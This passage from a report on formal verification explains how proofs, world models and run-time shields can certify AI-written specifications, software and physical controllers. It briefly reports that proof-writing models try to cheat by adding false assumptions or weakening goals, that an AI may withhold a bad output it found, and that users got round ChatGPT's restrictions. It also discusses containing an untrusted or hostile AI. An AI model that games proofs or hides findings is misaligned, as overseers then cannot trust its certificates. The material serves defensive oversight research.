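Bastounis and colleagues also describe a family of textbook definitions, each of which specifies the smallest number with some property. They prove that no program can always determine whether that number exists, even if the program could solve the halting problem. A translator that has to handle every such textbook therefore can't always determine when it should refuse.

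But a translator doesn't have to decide every case. It can refuse to translate the definition until the author proves that the number exists, just as a checker can refuse a program that might not halt. The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work arose because the process rewarded any proof that Lean accepted, not because of this limit.

### Planting errors in optimisation models

Language models now also translate written problems into optimisation models, such as the list of conditions and prices for the tank. The solver then finds the best answer to whatever problem the optimisation model describes. Two studies from July 2026 examined whether that problem matches the written one.

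*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) tests whether a model matches its problem description without using an answer key. Each number in the description has a role, such as a cost or a capacity, which determines how a correct model must respond when the number changes. If the tank's minimum level rises, the cheapest schedule can't become cheaper. If the pump's capacity drops to 0, no schedule can work, because customers will use 90 m³ and the tank contains 50. A model that omits the pump's limit would still return a schedule, which proves that the model is wrong.

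An earlier method cut a capacity to a thousandth of its value and raised an alarm if the best result changed by less than 5%. This can flag a correct model, because if the best solution leaves a depot closed, shrinking that depot's capacity doesn't change the result. Li and Hai tried both methods on 326 correct models. The earlier method flagged 54.9% of them, and theirs flagged none.

They then created 6,947 faulty models, each by planting one error in a correct model. The table shows the share of these that their tests caught, for some of the error types. One version of the tests used a human-written reference for the problem's structure, and the other used only the model and the roles of its numbers.

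| Planted error | Caught with a reference | Caught without |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising instead of maximising, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| A limit that points the wrong way | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| A cost or reward left out | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| A condition left out | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Every cost or reward doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% |

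The tests with a reference caught 56.1% of formulation errors across the five most common kinds (all but the last two in the table).

Li and Hai prove that some of these zeros are unavoidable. Doubling every cost is harmless, because the same schedule remains the cheapest. A missing condition is more serious, and without a reference the tests omit it too, because they take their list of conditions from the model itself.

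Even with a reference, the tests can miss a partial omission. For example, the faulty tank specification limits only the final level, in the third hour. It still passes the test that raises the minimum to 200 m³, because that change makes both it and the full specification impossible to meet.

Comparing answers would also miss many planted errors. Of 5,545 faulty models that the tests could in principle detect, 1,321 gave the same best value as the correct model. Li and Hai's tests caught 40.4% of those.

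Li and Hai's guarantee of no false alarms assumes that each number's role is labelled correctly, so the labels are themselves a small specification that can be wrong. When they applied the tests to models written by a language model, the same language model supplied the labels in a separate pass. On one benchmark, the tests flagged 155 of the 562 generated models whose best value matched the published answer. Li and Hai examined all 155 and traced 76.8% of the flags to wrong labels. In the rest, the generated model was faulty even though its best value matched.

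A language model acting as judge caught more errors than the tests but also wrongly rejected more correct models. On a smaller set, DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 91.7% of the planted errors, against 47.7% for the tests, and wrongly rejected 20.0% of the correct models. Only the tests gave a proof with each rejection.

### Comparing a model with a reference

*ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) compares each generated model with a reference model and certifies where the two agree or differ. To show that they allow the same solutions, a program looks for multipliers that derive each model's conditions from the other's. The calculation that derived the missing tank rule from the 85 budget works this way. To show that they differ, the program produces a solution that one allows and the other forbids, such as the schedule (0, 20, 40). A separate program then checks this evidence using exact fractions.

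Zhu and Xu gave three language models 173 problems in two wordings each, for 346 attempts per model. GPT-5.4 wrote a usable optimisation model in 334 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 156 and Qwen3.5 in 196. Of these, 49 from GPT-5.4, 35 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 25 from Qwen3.5 ran successfully but provably differed from the reference in at least one respect.

These figures don't translate directly into error rates. Some differences are harmless. Doubling every cost, for example, changes a model's best value but not its best schedule. The comparison was often inconclusive, too. It first has to match the variables of the two models, and when that succeeded, it determined whether they allowed the same solutions in 114 of 277 cases for GPT-5.4, 45 of 130 for Sonnet and 87 of 164 for Qwen. The undecided cases could include more errors. The method also needs a reference, which people usually lack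 when they ask an AI system to write the model.

### What each remedy catches

The simplest remedy is to have people read the statement. This works best when the statement is short and uses familiar ideas, like the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. A reader who knows the subject can notice, for example, that a sorting specification never mentions the input. The reader also has to check every definition the statement uses, because a line that looks right can depend on a function that returns 0 when it has no value to return.

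In a well-known defence of formal methods, the computer scientist Anthony Hall argued that the mathematics needed for specifications is easy. Donaldson has found specifications harder to write than Hall's argument suggests. The mathematics of the tank is easy, but a moment's inattention is enough to leave out two of its three hourly rules.

People can also test a specification against known bad outputs. For sorting, they would check that it rejects the empty list and a list of repeated 1s. They should also submit good outputs, to find conditions that are too strict. To check that the assumptions can be met, someone gives one realistic situation that meets them all, and the proof assistant confirms that it does. This test would expose the contradictory assumptions about water use, because no customers meet them.

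Such tests catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for. An AI system can widen the search by looking for accepted outputs that people would reject, and people can check what it finds without trusting it. If it produces the schedule (0, 20, 40), for example, an operator can see that the level falls to 10. If it reports nothing, the specification may still be wrong, because the AI may have missed a bad output or withheld one.

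Another remedy is to have two people write the specification separately and compare the results. If a proof assistant can prove the two versions equivalent, a slip by either writer is unlikely to have survived. If the versions differ, an output that only one of them accepts shows people exactly what they have to decide. The comparison can't catch a mistake that both writers made, which is likely if they worked from the same vague request. Two language models may share more mistakes than two people would, particularly if they were trained on similar data. A comparison may also be inconclusive even for fairly simple models, as Zhu and Xu's many undecided cases show.

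Writing the formal statement without AI help prevents a generator from choosing an easier claim than the one people wanted. The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem had this protection, because people wrote the statement that the agents had to prove. People can still make mistakes when they write the statement. Li and Hai compared the official models in one widely used benchmark with its official answers and found that they disagreed in 18 of 207 problems.

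People can still use AI systems to find flaws in a statement they wrote themselves. In the tank example, an operator would write the rules and ask an AI system for the worst schedule those rules allow. Only after adding the missing limits for the first two hours would the operator freeze the specification and ask for a schedule.

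## What has been certified about AI-written software

Outside mathematics, certification has advanced furthest in software. A program is an exact text that a processor runs by fixed rules, so certifying one requires a simpler world model than certifying a plan for a hospital. The same methods work whether a person or an AI system wrote the code.

### Three properties of one short function

Many encryption programs contain a function that compares two lists of numbers. It should return 255 if the lists are identical and 0 if they differ, and the result determines whether the program uses a secret. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports a faulty version of this function in an implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers.

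The function keeps a 16-bit number $d$, which starts at 0. Wherever two corresponding entries in the lists differ in a bit, it turns on the same bit of $d$. It then subtracts 1, divides by 256, drops the remainder and keeps the last eight bits of the result. If the lists are identical, $d$ is 0, and subtracting 1 wraps round to the largest 32-bit number, so the function returns 255, which means the lists match. If the only difference is a 5 in place of a 6, $d$ is 3 and the function correctly returns 0. But if the differences turn on every bit of $d$, $d$ is 65,535. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 256 then gives 255, so the function returns 255 even though the lists differ. Dividing by 65,536 instead fixes the mistake.

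There are three kinds of property that people might want to certify about such a function:

- **Crash-freedom** means that the program never crashes and never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The faulty function has this property, provided the two lists are the same length.
- **Functional correctness** means that the program computes what its specification says. The faulty function fails here. Once Ho and colleagues had corrected the division, their tools proved automatically that it returns 255 exactly when the lists are equal.
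- **Security against a stated attacker** means that someone with certain powers can't learn or do certain things.

A correct program can still be insecure. For example, suppose a function compares a six-digit PIN with the right one and stops at the first wrong digit. It always gives the right answer, but an attacker who can time it learns how many leading digits were right. They can then find the PIN one digit at a time in at most 60 guesses, instead of up to a million. A proof that the function is secure against an attacker who sees only its answers would be valid, but it wouldn't cover an attacker who can also time it.

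Security proofs for encryption usually also assume that some mathematical problem is too hard for the attacker to solve. Nobody has proved this for any of the problems in use, and a proof would settle whether P and NP differ.

### Half a day for each line

seL4, the operating-system kernel Donaldson used to show how much work proofs once took, had about 19 lines of proof for each of its 8,700 lines of C. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives a higher total of 200,000 lines of proof and puts the work at 20 person-years, or about half a working day for each line of C. The proof of CompCert, a C compiler, took three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Few programs were important enough to justify this much work.

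Language models began to change the cost of verification in 2025. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, then new, as surprisingly good at proofs. It could complete many complex steps alone but needed an expert to manage it. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann argued for pairing language models with proof checkers, as Donaldson later did. He expected verification to become much cheaper, and said he would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code.

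Models have improved quickly on benchmarks. When Verina appeared in 2025, the best model tested on it proved fewer than 5% of its theorems in a single attempt. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) proved or disproved the statements in all 189 Verina tasks and in 597 of the 600 tasks in NTP4VC, which draws its statements from industrial software.

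The comparison isn't like for like, because Ganguly and colleagues' system, EasyProver, runs many copies of Anthropic's Fable 5 model at once and used more than 300 for its hardest proofs. The tasks were also public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. But memorising a task can't make a false proof pass, because EasyProver freezes each statement before the search begins and has comparator check the finished proof.

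Provers had solved nearly all the problems in these benchmarks, so Ganguly and colleagues made a harder one. An AI agent solved programming puzzles in Rust, software translated the solutions into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about them. EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 statements (52.7%), with a limit of 30 minutes for each.

These statements are harder partly because they concern programs as a computer runs them, where numbers can overflow and a program may refer to list positions that don't exist.

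### Crash-freedom for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, published the widest set of software proofs described so far in this report. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that all the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software.

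OSS-Fuzz relies on fuzz tests, which are short programs that run a library on a stream of automatically generated inputs to check for crashes. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but like any testing it can miss an input that causes a crash.

Claude turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements about every input and proved them for 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that programmers write into the code for the program to test as it runs.

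A small example shows how a proof can cover every input. Suppose a decompression program writes its output into a space of 100 bytes. It keeps a count $r$ of the room left, and $w$ is the number of bytes written so far. The proof establishes that

$$w+r=100\quad\text{and}\quad r\ge 0$$

at every moment. Both hold at the start, when $w$ is 0 and $r$ is 100. Before the program writes the next $k$ bytes, it checks that $k\le r$. Writing them raises $w$ by $k$ and lowers $r$ by $k$, so both conditions still hold. The program therefore never writes past the end of the space, however long the input is.

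If the programmer had forgotten the check, the proof would fail at that step, because the program could try to write 4 bytes with only 3 bytes of room left. On a real computer, $r$ would then wrap around to more than four billion, and the program would keep writing over other data. RBC-Ukraine reports that Claude found a similar bug, in which a counter could drop below zero during decompression and let the program write outside its limits. Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, which few fuzz tests would try.

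Claude also repaired bugs and proved the repaired code safe. The certificate covers only the repaired version, so people who still run the old one have no guarantee.

Smith's figure of 180 million lines is about 750,000 lines of proof per entry point. Rocq checks every line, so people need to review only the property and the assumptions, as with Fermat's Last Theorem.

### What those certificates assume

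The proofs concern machine code for RISC-V, a processor design, and a mathematical model of Linux. This table lists their assumptions, with an example of a failure that each one leaves out:

| What the certificate covers | A failure outside it |
|---|---|
| A normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion | The library decompresses a file into the wrong text |
| The calls that the fuzz test makes | A crash in a function the test never calls |
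| Inputs under 64 MB | A crash that needs a 70 MB file |
| A model of a RISC-V processor | A crash in the version compiled for an ordinary laptop |
| One thread | A data race between two threads |
| Static linking, with all the code in one file | A crash after the computer loads a different version of a shared library |
| A model of Linux | The real Linux responds in a way the model rules out |
| Rocq's kernel and the formal definitions | A kernel bug, or a model that doesn't match the processor's manual |

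Anthropic itself stresses, as RBC-Ukraine reports, that verified software isn't free of all bugs.

Serious failures often fall outside the first row. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes two flaws that language models found without formal proofs. One could let Caliptra, a component that checks a chip's firmware, run unverified firmware. The other could let a Mac user take ownership of files they shouldn't control. A program with either flaw can run and exit normally while doing what an attacker wants.

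The RISC-V assumption may not last long. In October 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor design in most laptops and servers. Leip's company, the security firm Zellic, believes this is the first such proof to be published. Leip says that x86 is much more widely used than RISC-V but notably harder to model.

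Proofs about machine code don't require trusting the compiler or any supporting code it adds. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a bug in such supporting code. Claude helped test a verified version of the compression program zlib, written in Lean, on 105 million generated inputs. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program needs and which the proofs didn't cover.

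### Correctness for Microsoft's cryptography

Ho and colleagues proved a stronger property of much less code. They worked on SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, and proved that 16,680 lines of Rust never fail at run time and compute what the published standards require.

The tool Aeneas translates Rust into Lean and makes explicit every operation that could fail. For example, one function finds the remainder when a number $x$ is divided by 3,329. Because division is slow, the function multiplies $x$ by 1,290,168, shifts the bits to divide by $2^{32}$, and rounds down to get the quotient. For $x=5{,}000$, this gives 1.50, which rounds down to 1, so the remainder is 5,000 − 3,329 = 1,671.

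The theorem is that the function succeeds and returns the right remainder whenever $x$ is less than twice 3,329. Proving this in Lean requires showing that the product never exceeds the largest number the program can hold, that the subtraction never goes below zero, and that the answer is right. Anyone verifying code that calls the function must then prove that the code passes a small enough $x$.

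AI agents wrote almost all the proofs, which total about 125,000 lines, or 7.5 for each line of Rust. People reviewed the formal versions of the standards and the main theorems. During the proof stage, agents could not edit the specifications, the axioms or the program without a person's approval. This was sensible, because Ho and colleagues report that models still try to "cheat" by adding false assumptions or weakening the goal.

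One of the proofs shows that a loop in ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging secret keys, always stops. The loop draws pseudorandom numbers and keeps those below 3,329 until it has enough, so it would run forever if it kept drawing numbers that were too large. But the function that produces the numbers never maps two of its finitely many possible states to the same state, so the sequence eventually returns to its starting point. That point contains a run of zeros, which are small enough to keep, so the loop must have enough numbers after a few cycles. An agent wrote the 1,400-line proof in under an hour. Because the cycle is astronomically long, the theorem doesn't rule out the loop being very slow.

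The project also certified a program written by an AI. SymCrypt had no Rust version of ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, so an agent wrote one, using the standard and Microsoft's existing code as guides. The program has 3,352 lines of Rust and about 35,000 lines of proof. It creates signatures as fast as Microsoft's C version and checks them more than twice as fast. Microsoft doesn't distribute it yet, and about 45% of the project's verified lines belong to experimental components like this one.

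Ho and colleagues estimate that the proofs cost a few dollars for each line of Rust. At three dollars a line, the ML-DSA proofs would cost about $10,000. The estimate excludes the time experts spent on specifications and tools, and cryptography differs from operating-system code, so we can't compare the cost directly with seL4's. Even so, a few dollars a line is far less than the price of half a day of an expert's time. The cost is also falling. On seven hard proofs, Anthropic's Opus 5 was about 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.8, and it was the only model tested that finished all seven in single sessions.

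### Where verified cryptography can still fail

SymCrypt's certificates cover less of the machine than the Anthropic ones do. Ho and colleagues assume that the Rust compiler, Aeneas's translation into Lean, and their own models of special processor instructions are correct. They copied those models from the manufacturers' manuals and tested them on real hardware. Some proofs rely on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

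The certificates don't cover timing attacks either. The code is designed so that its running time shouldn't depend on secrets, but the proofs establish only that its answers are right. SymCrypt's developers look for timing leaks with separate tests on the compiled code. A hospital that needed protection from timing attacks would therefore be relying partly on testing.

Firefox, Signal and OpenSSH use libcrux, a cryptographic library that its maker, CE Labs, has partly verified. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reported five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Both claims could be true, because a library called "verified" usually also contains unverified code, and users run all of it.

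Symbolic Software's *Applied Cryptography* goes further and describes five attacks that exploit differences between Rust code and its translation by hax, which CE Labs uses as SymCrypt uses Aeneas. If the account is right, a proof can hold for the translation but not for the program. This is one side's account, but Ho and colleagues also assume that the translation matches the program, and they state this openly.

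People can sometimes close such gaps with another proof. Category Labs, which builds blockchain software, first proved a property of a mathematical model of its design. Doing so exposed a bug before anyone had written the program. Later it proved that the C++ function behaves like the model.

### What the price per line leaves out

Certification of crash-freedom spread to 123 libraries partly because the specification is nearly the same for every program. No library is meant to corrupt memory, and the fuzz tests already showed which functions to call. Functional correctness needs a new specification for each program, and writing those specifications is now most of the human work.

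Cryptography is an easy case because public standards define the right answers, but translating a standard into Lean still takes experts. Ho and colleagues condensed 25,729 lines of standards text into 2,827 lines of definitions, kept them close enough to the original to compare line by line, and ran them on official test examples. They also proved that decryption reverses encryption in the specification. A mistranslated formula would probably have made this false.

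Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* gives a similar account of a proof about a cryptographic protocol. Most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. A full protocol can require people to audit a thousand lines of Lean. Claude made the auditing easier by producing a document that put the Lean beside the English.

A test reported by Help Net Security gives some evidence that much of the difficulty is knowing which rule a program should obey. Anthropic asked a model to find 21 known bugs by writing informal proofs that the code was correct. The model found all 21 when researchers told it the rule for each program, but eight when it had to work out the rules from the code.

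Proofs also need upkeep, because a proof about one version of a program may fail on the next. Ho and colleagues say that frequent changes to code and tools require many repairs, and that agents now make most of them. Agents can repair a proof easily when the code changes but the specification stays the same. If a customer asks for a new feature, someone has to decide what the new specification should require and check that it still forbids everything the old one was meant to forbid.

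Engineers may also decline to use verified code. Earlier verified libraries often came from tools that generated the program along with its proof, and product teams worried that they couldn't maintain the generated code. Partly for this reason, Ho and colleagues verify Rust code that engineers write themselves. De Moura, who created Lean, plans to use the same approach for the messaging app Signal in a project called Signal Shot.

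For much other software, nobody has decided exactly what the correct behaviour is. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. Suppose a hospital wants a program that passes messages to its doctors. An AI system can now probably prove that the program never crashes, and perhaps that every urgent message reaches someone within a minute if the network works. But first the hospital has to decide which messages are urgent, whether an urgent message may wake an off-duty doctor, and who should get the message if she doesn't answer.

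## Constraints on effects in the physical world

Proofs about software cover what a computer does, but people often want a guarantee about the physical effects. An AI system could write a control program for a water tank's pump and prove that the program always gives the output its specification requires. The water could still fall below its minimum level on a hot afternoon if customers used more than the specification's author expected. A certificate about the water level therefore needs a world model that covers demand as well as the pump.

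*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls for developers of powerful AI to provide such certificates. In its proposed design, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier (the checker) then certifies that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model.

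The world model should include every effect that matters to the specification, and where its builders are unsure, it should allow too many possible outcomes rather than too few. The specification must also be possible to meet in full. Dalrymple and colleagues are therefore asking for satisficing, in which an AI has no reason to push further once it has met its specification, unlike an AI with an unlimited goal.

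### The tank when demand is uncertain

The schedule (40, 0, 20) was the cheapest when customers used exactly 30 m³ an hour. Suppose instead that they may use anywhere from 25 to 35. If they use 35 every hour, the schedule leaves 55 m³ after the first hour, 20 after the second and 5 after the third, which is below the minimum of 20.

Pumping 35 m³ in the last hour instead of 20 fixes this. To certify the new schedule, a checker needs to check only two cases, because higher demand always means a lower tank level. The tank is most likely to run low if customers use 35 m³ every hour, and to overfill if they use 25 m³.

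| Hour | Pumped (m³) | Level if customers use 35 | Level if customers use 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 65 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 35 | 20 | 50 |

Every level is between 20 and 90, so the schedule is safe for every pattern of demand in the range. It costs 110 instead of 80. No fixed schedule can give the same guarantee for less, because the pump now has to add at least 75 m³ and the earlier multipliers give a lower bound on the cost of 2 × 75 − 40 = 110.

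If customers use 40 m³ an hour, the level falls to 10 after two hours. The certificate is still correct, because it covers only demand between 25 and 35 m³ an hour.

The operators could ask for a certificate that covers demand from 25 to 50 m³ an hour, but no fixed pumping schedule meets the constraint across that whole range. If customers use 50 m³ an hour, the pump has to run at full capacity throughout for the tank to end with 20 m³. If they use only 25, the same schedule leaves 95 m³ in the tank, which is too much.

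With any world model, allowing for more possibilities makes a certificate cover more of what could happen, but fewer outputs pass, and eventually none do. Someone has to decide which possibilities to include, based on evidence such as water meter readings and weather records, which the checker does not have.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same treatment for people, whose behaviour is too complicated to predict exactly. The world model would contain a set of possible actions for each person, and the checker would approve the AI's output only if it met the safety constraint for all of those actions.

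### Weaker guarantees

Let $W$ be the set of situations that the world model allows. The certificate for (40, 0, 35) is a robust guarantee, which means that the output $x$ is safe in every $w\in W$. Operators who can't rule out demand above 35 may still know that it is rare. They can then ask for a probabilistic guarantee, which limits the chance of failure to some number $\delta$:

$$\Pr(x\text{ is unsafe})\le\delta.$$

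Suppose the chance that demand leaves the range is at most $\epsilon$ in each hour, given that it has stayed inside until then. A schedule that is safe within the range then stays safe for $n$ hours with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, this bound is about 97% for three hours, 79% for a day and 18% for a week. For the bound to reach 99% over a year, $\epsilon$ would have to be about one in 870,000.

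These are lower limits, because the tank may survive an hour of unusual demand. But they depend on $\epsilon$ being right for the day in question, and a yearly average could be far too low for a heatwave.

Estimating small probabilities takes a lot of evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. However, a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing this test, and it would take about three million miles without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%. Dalrymple and colleagues add that conditions may change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

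The weakest kind of guarantee is convergence, which means the checker's estimate of the risk approaches the true value as the checker runs more computation. For example, a checker might simulate the tank on randomly chosen days and count the failures. If one day in ten million leads to a failure, a million simulated days have about a 90% chance of showing none. The operators can't tell from convergence alone how far the current estimate is from the true risk.

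Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a human-readable proof. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the checker also tracks how much it has yet to cover.

### Controllers that stay in a safe region

A controller that reads the tank's gauge every hour can react to what customers do, so it can cope with demand between 25 and 50, which no fixed schedule can.

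The proof uses a safe region, which is a set of levels from which the controller can always keep the tank within its limits. Even at full capacity, the pump adds 40 m³ an hour while customers may take 50, so the level can fall by 10. With $k$ hours left, the tank therefore needs at least $20+10k$ m³. If $L$ is the level, let

$$h(L,k)=L-(20+10k).$$

A level is in the safe region if $h$ is at least 0 and $L$ is at most 90. A checker has to confirm three things:

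1. Every level in the region is acceptable. This holds because $20+10k$ is never below 20.
2. The tank starts in the region. With three hours left it needs 50 m³, which is exactly what it has.
3. From every level in the region, some pump setting keeps the next level in the region, whatever customers use between 25 and 50.

For the third, the amount pumped, $x$, must be enough if customers use 50 and not too much if they use 25. This means that

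$$60+10k-L\;\le\;x\;\le\;115-L.$$

The lower end is at most the 40 m³ the pump can deliver, because $L$ is at least $20+10k$. The upper end is at least 25, because $L$ is at most 90. When three or fewer hours remain, the lower end is below the upper end, so a suitable setting always exists. The level starts in the region and can therefore stay there every hour.

Engineers call a function like $h$ a barrier function. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, discusses this and similar certificates. Writing one by hand may be hopeless for a system such as a neural network that controls a power grid, but people can train another neural network to serve as the certificate. Checking that certificate takes much less work than finding it.

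The inequalities for $x$ also give the operators a run-time shield, which is a small program between the controller and the pump that blocks any action that could take the tank out of the safe region. Suppose an untrusted AI system chooses the pump settings and tries to save money:

- In the first hour, the shield allows only 40. If customers use 30, the level rises to 60.
- In the second hour, the shield allows 20 to 40. The AI asks for 0, because water is most expensive then, and the shield raises this to 20. If customers use 30 again, the level falls to 50.
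- In the third hour, the shield allows 20 to 40 and the AI chooses 20. If customers use 30, the tank ends with 40 m³.

The total cost is 140. The guarantee depends only on the shield, the gauge, the pump and the assumed range of demand, so nobody had to examine the AI.

Each of these can fail. If the gauge can read up to 5 m³ too high, the shield must require 5 m³ more at every hour. A tank that starts at 50 m³ then fails the second condition.

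The guarantee also has a time limit. With six hours left, the level would have to end the hour between 70 and 90 m³ to stay in the safe region. That band is 20 m³ wide, but demand can vary by 25 m³, so no setting is sure to keep the level within it. The operators would have to certify a shorter period and then renew the certificate.

A monitor can watch for demand outside the range. If the level falls faster than the world model allows, the operators know that the certificate no longer applies and can open a reserve supply. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for self-driving cars. Monitors check the world model's assumptions during the drive, and if the assumptions fail, a backup system takes over. The backup has fewer safety rules to obey and makes fewer assumptions about its surroundings.

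The evidence from real machines mostly concerns the software inside them. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that verified software can resist attackers, but weaker evidence that anyone can certify where a helicopter will fly, or certify an AI that flies it. Ammann presents certified control of physical systems as a stage the programme still has to reach, after cybersecurity.

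### Proof as the only adequate standard

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling an AI more intelligent than people. They note that testing can miss weaknesses, and they think a hostile AI will very likely find and exploit one in any system not proven safe. But even the most intelligent AI can't prove something false or do what is provably impossible, and cheap, reliable hardware can check its proofs.

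The record of testing gives them some support. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, note that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its restrictions within a day. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. That is a strong argument for modelling the world, though the improvement didn't require machine-checked proofs.

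Tegmark and Omohundro propose building the checks into physical devices. Chips would run only certified programs, drones would fly only with a proof of safety, and DNA synthesisers, which manufacture genetic material to order, would also need a proof before making anything. A terrorist who wanted to spread an engineered virus would then face a check at every stage. Tegmark and Omohundro would first secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then the chips that run advanced AI.

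They acknowledge that a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to specify, and suggest starting with easier ones, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Elsewhere they mention that for 15 years the code that guarded American nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was "00000000". A proof that nobody could launch without the code would have been valid throughout, even though anyone could have entered the right code by trying eight zeros.

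The claim that an AI can't do what is provably impossible holds only in the world model used for the proof. The real world may allow what the proof rules out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. They propose extending the proofs to the hardware, and eventually to the laws of physics. Each extension closes some gaps, but people still have to inspect and measure the actual device to find out whether it matches the model.

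Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof of a safety property only if the property follows from the axioms. One defender of the proposal argued that it guarantees a proof of any safety property a system has, but a system can have a property that the chosen axioms don't prove, as with the programs that never halt. Omohundro gives a better answer, that people should design systems so that their safety can be proved, as with the two valves that depend on one switch.

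### Missing models and missing data

Andrew Dickson, who wrote a detailed critique of these proposals, accepts that formal verification works for software but doubts that it can give strong guarantees about physical outcomes. His example is the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so by that estimate perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

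Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict how a new virus will affect people is to simulate it in a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 simulated minutes of an especially simple cell, and the human body has about 36 trillion cells.

A simulation also needs data about its starting point. Scientists at Google mapped about one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up over a million petabytes.

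Another critic pointed out that protecting a program from other people is easier to specify than protecting other people from the program. A proof can establish that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But the program might also send a series of ordinary requests over the internet that trigger a bug in someone else's server. To rule that out, the world model would have to describe every server the program might reach, including bugs that nobody has found.

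Dickson expects AI to help with writing proofs but sees little evidence that it will help with modeling the physical world. Progress since then fits this distinction, as AI systems have become much better at proofs, but that ability isn't enough to determine how a virus behaves.

### Bounds instead of predictions

Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 framework, published a reply to these critics before she took charge of the British programme. Her main answer is that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is useful if 50 is the limit that matters, even if it can't predict the temperature at any given moment. The tank's certificate likewise didn't require predicting what customers would do.

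She applies this to viruses. A checker could compare every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, instead of simulating a body. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect people. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

This is a good answer to the claim that a whole-body simulation is necessary. But the checker would still need to reliably show that two proteins can't interact in the relevant way, and Ammann says the wider defence system she has in mind is beyond current capabilities. A sequence might also do harm without infecting anyone, for instance by instructing bacteria to make a poison, so showing that it can't enter a cell wouldn't be enough to show that it's harmless.

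Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark meant for a biosafety board to approve a list of DNA sequences and for synthesisers to make only those, never to work out for themselves which sequences are safe. Checking a sequence then requires only comparing strings, which a machine can do completely. The certificate establishes that a sequence is on the list, but whether the list is safe depends on what the board knows.

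The list would be a real safeguard, but it would do much less than the AI systems Tegmark and Omohundro imagine in their 2023 paper, which would release a biochemical design only if it were provably safe for humans. Dickson's objection applies fully to that proposal but hardly at all to the list.

Ammann thinks the approach suits subjects that people understand well scientifically, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

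### Does a world model only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, objects to the design of the three-part framework. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because its supporters now have to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time listing the threats that worry them and asking directly why each one would or wouldn't cause trouble.

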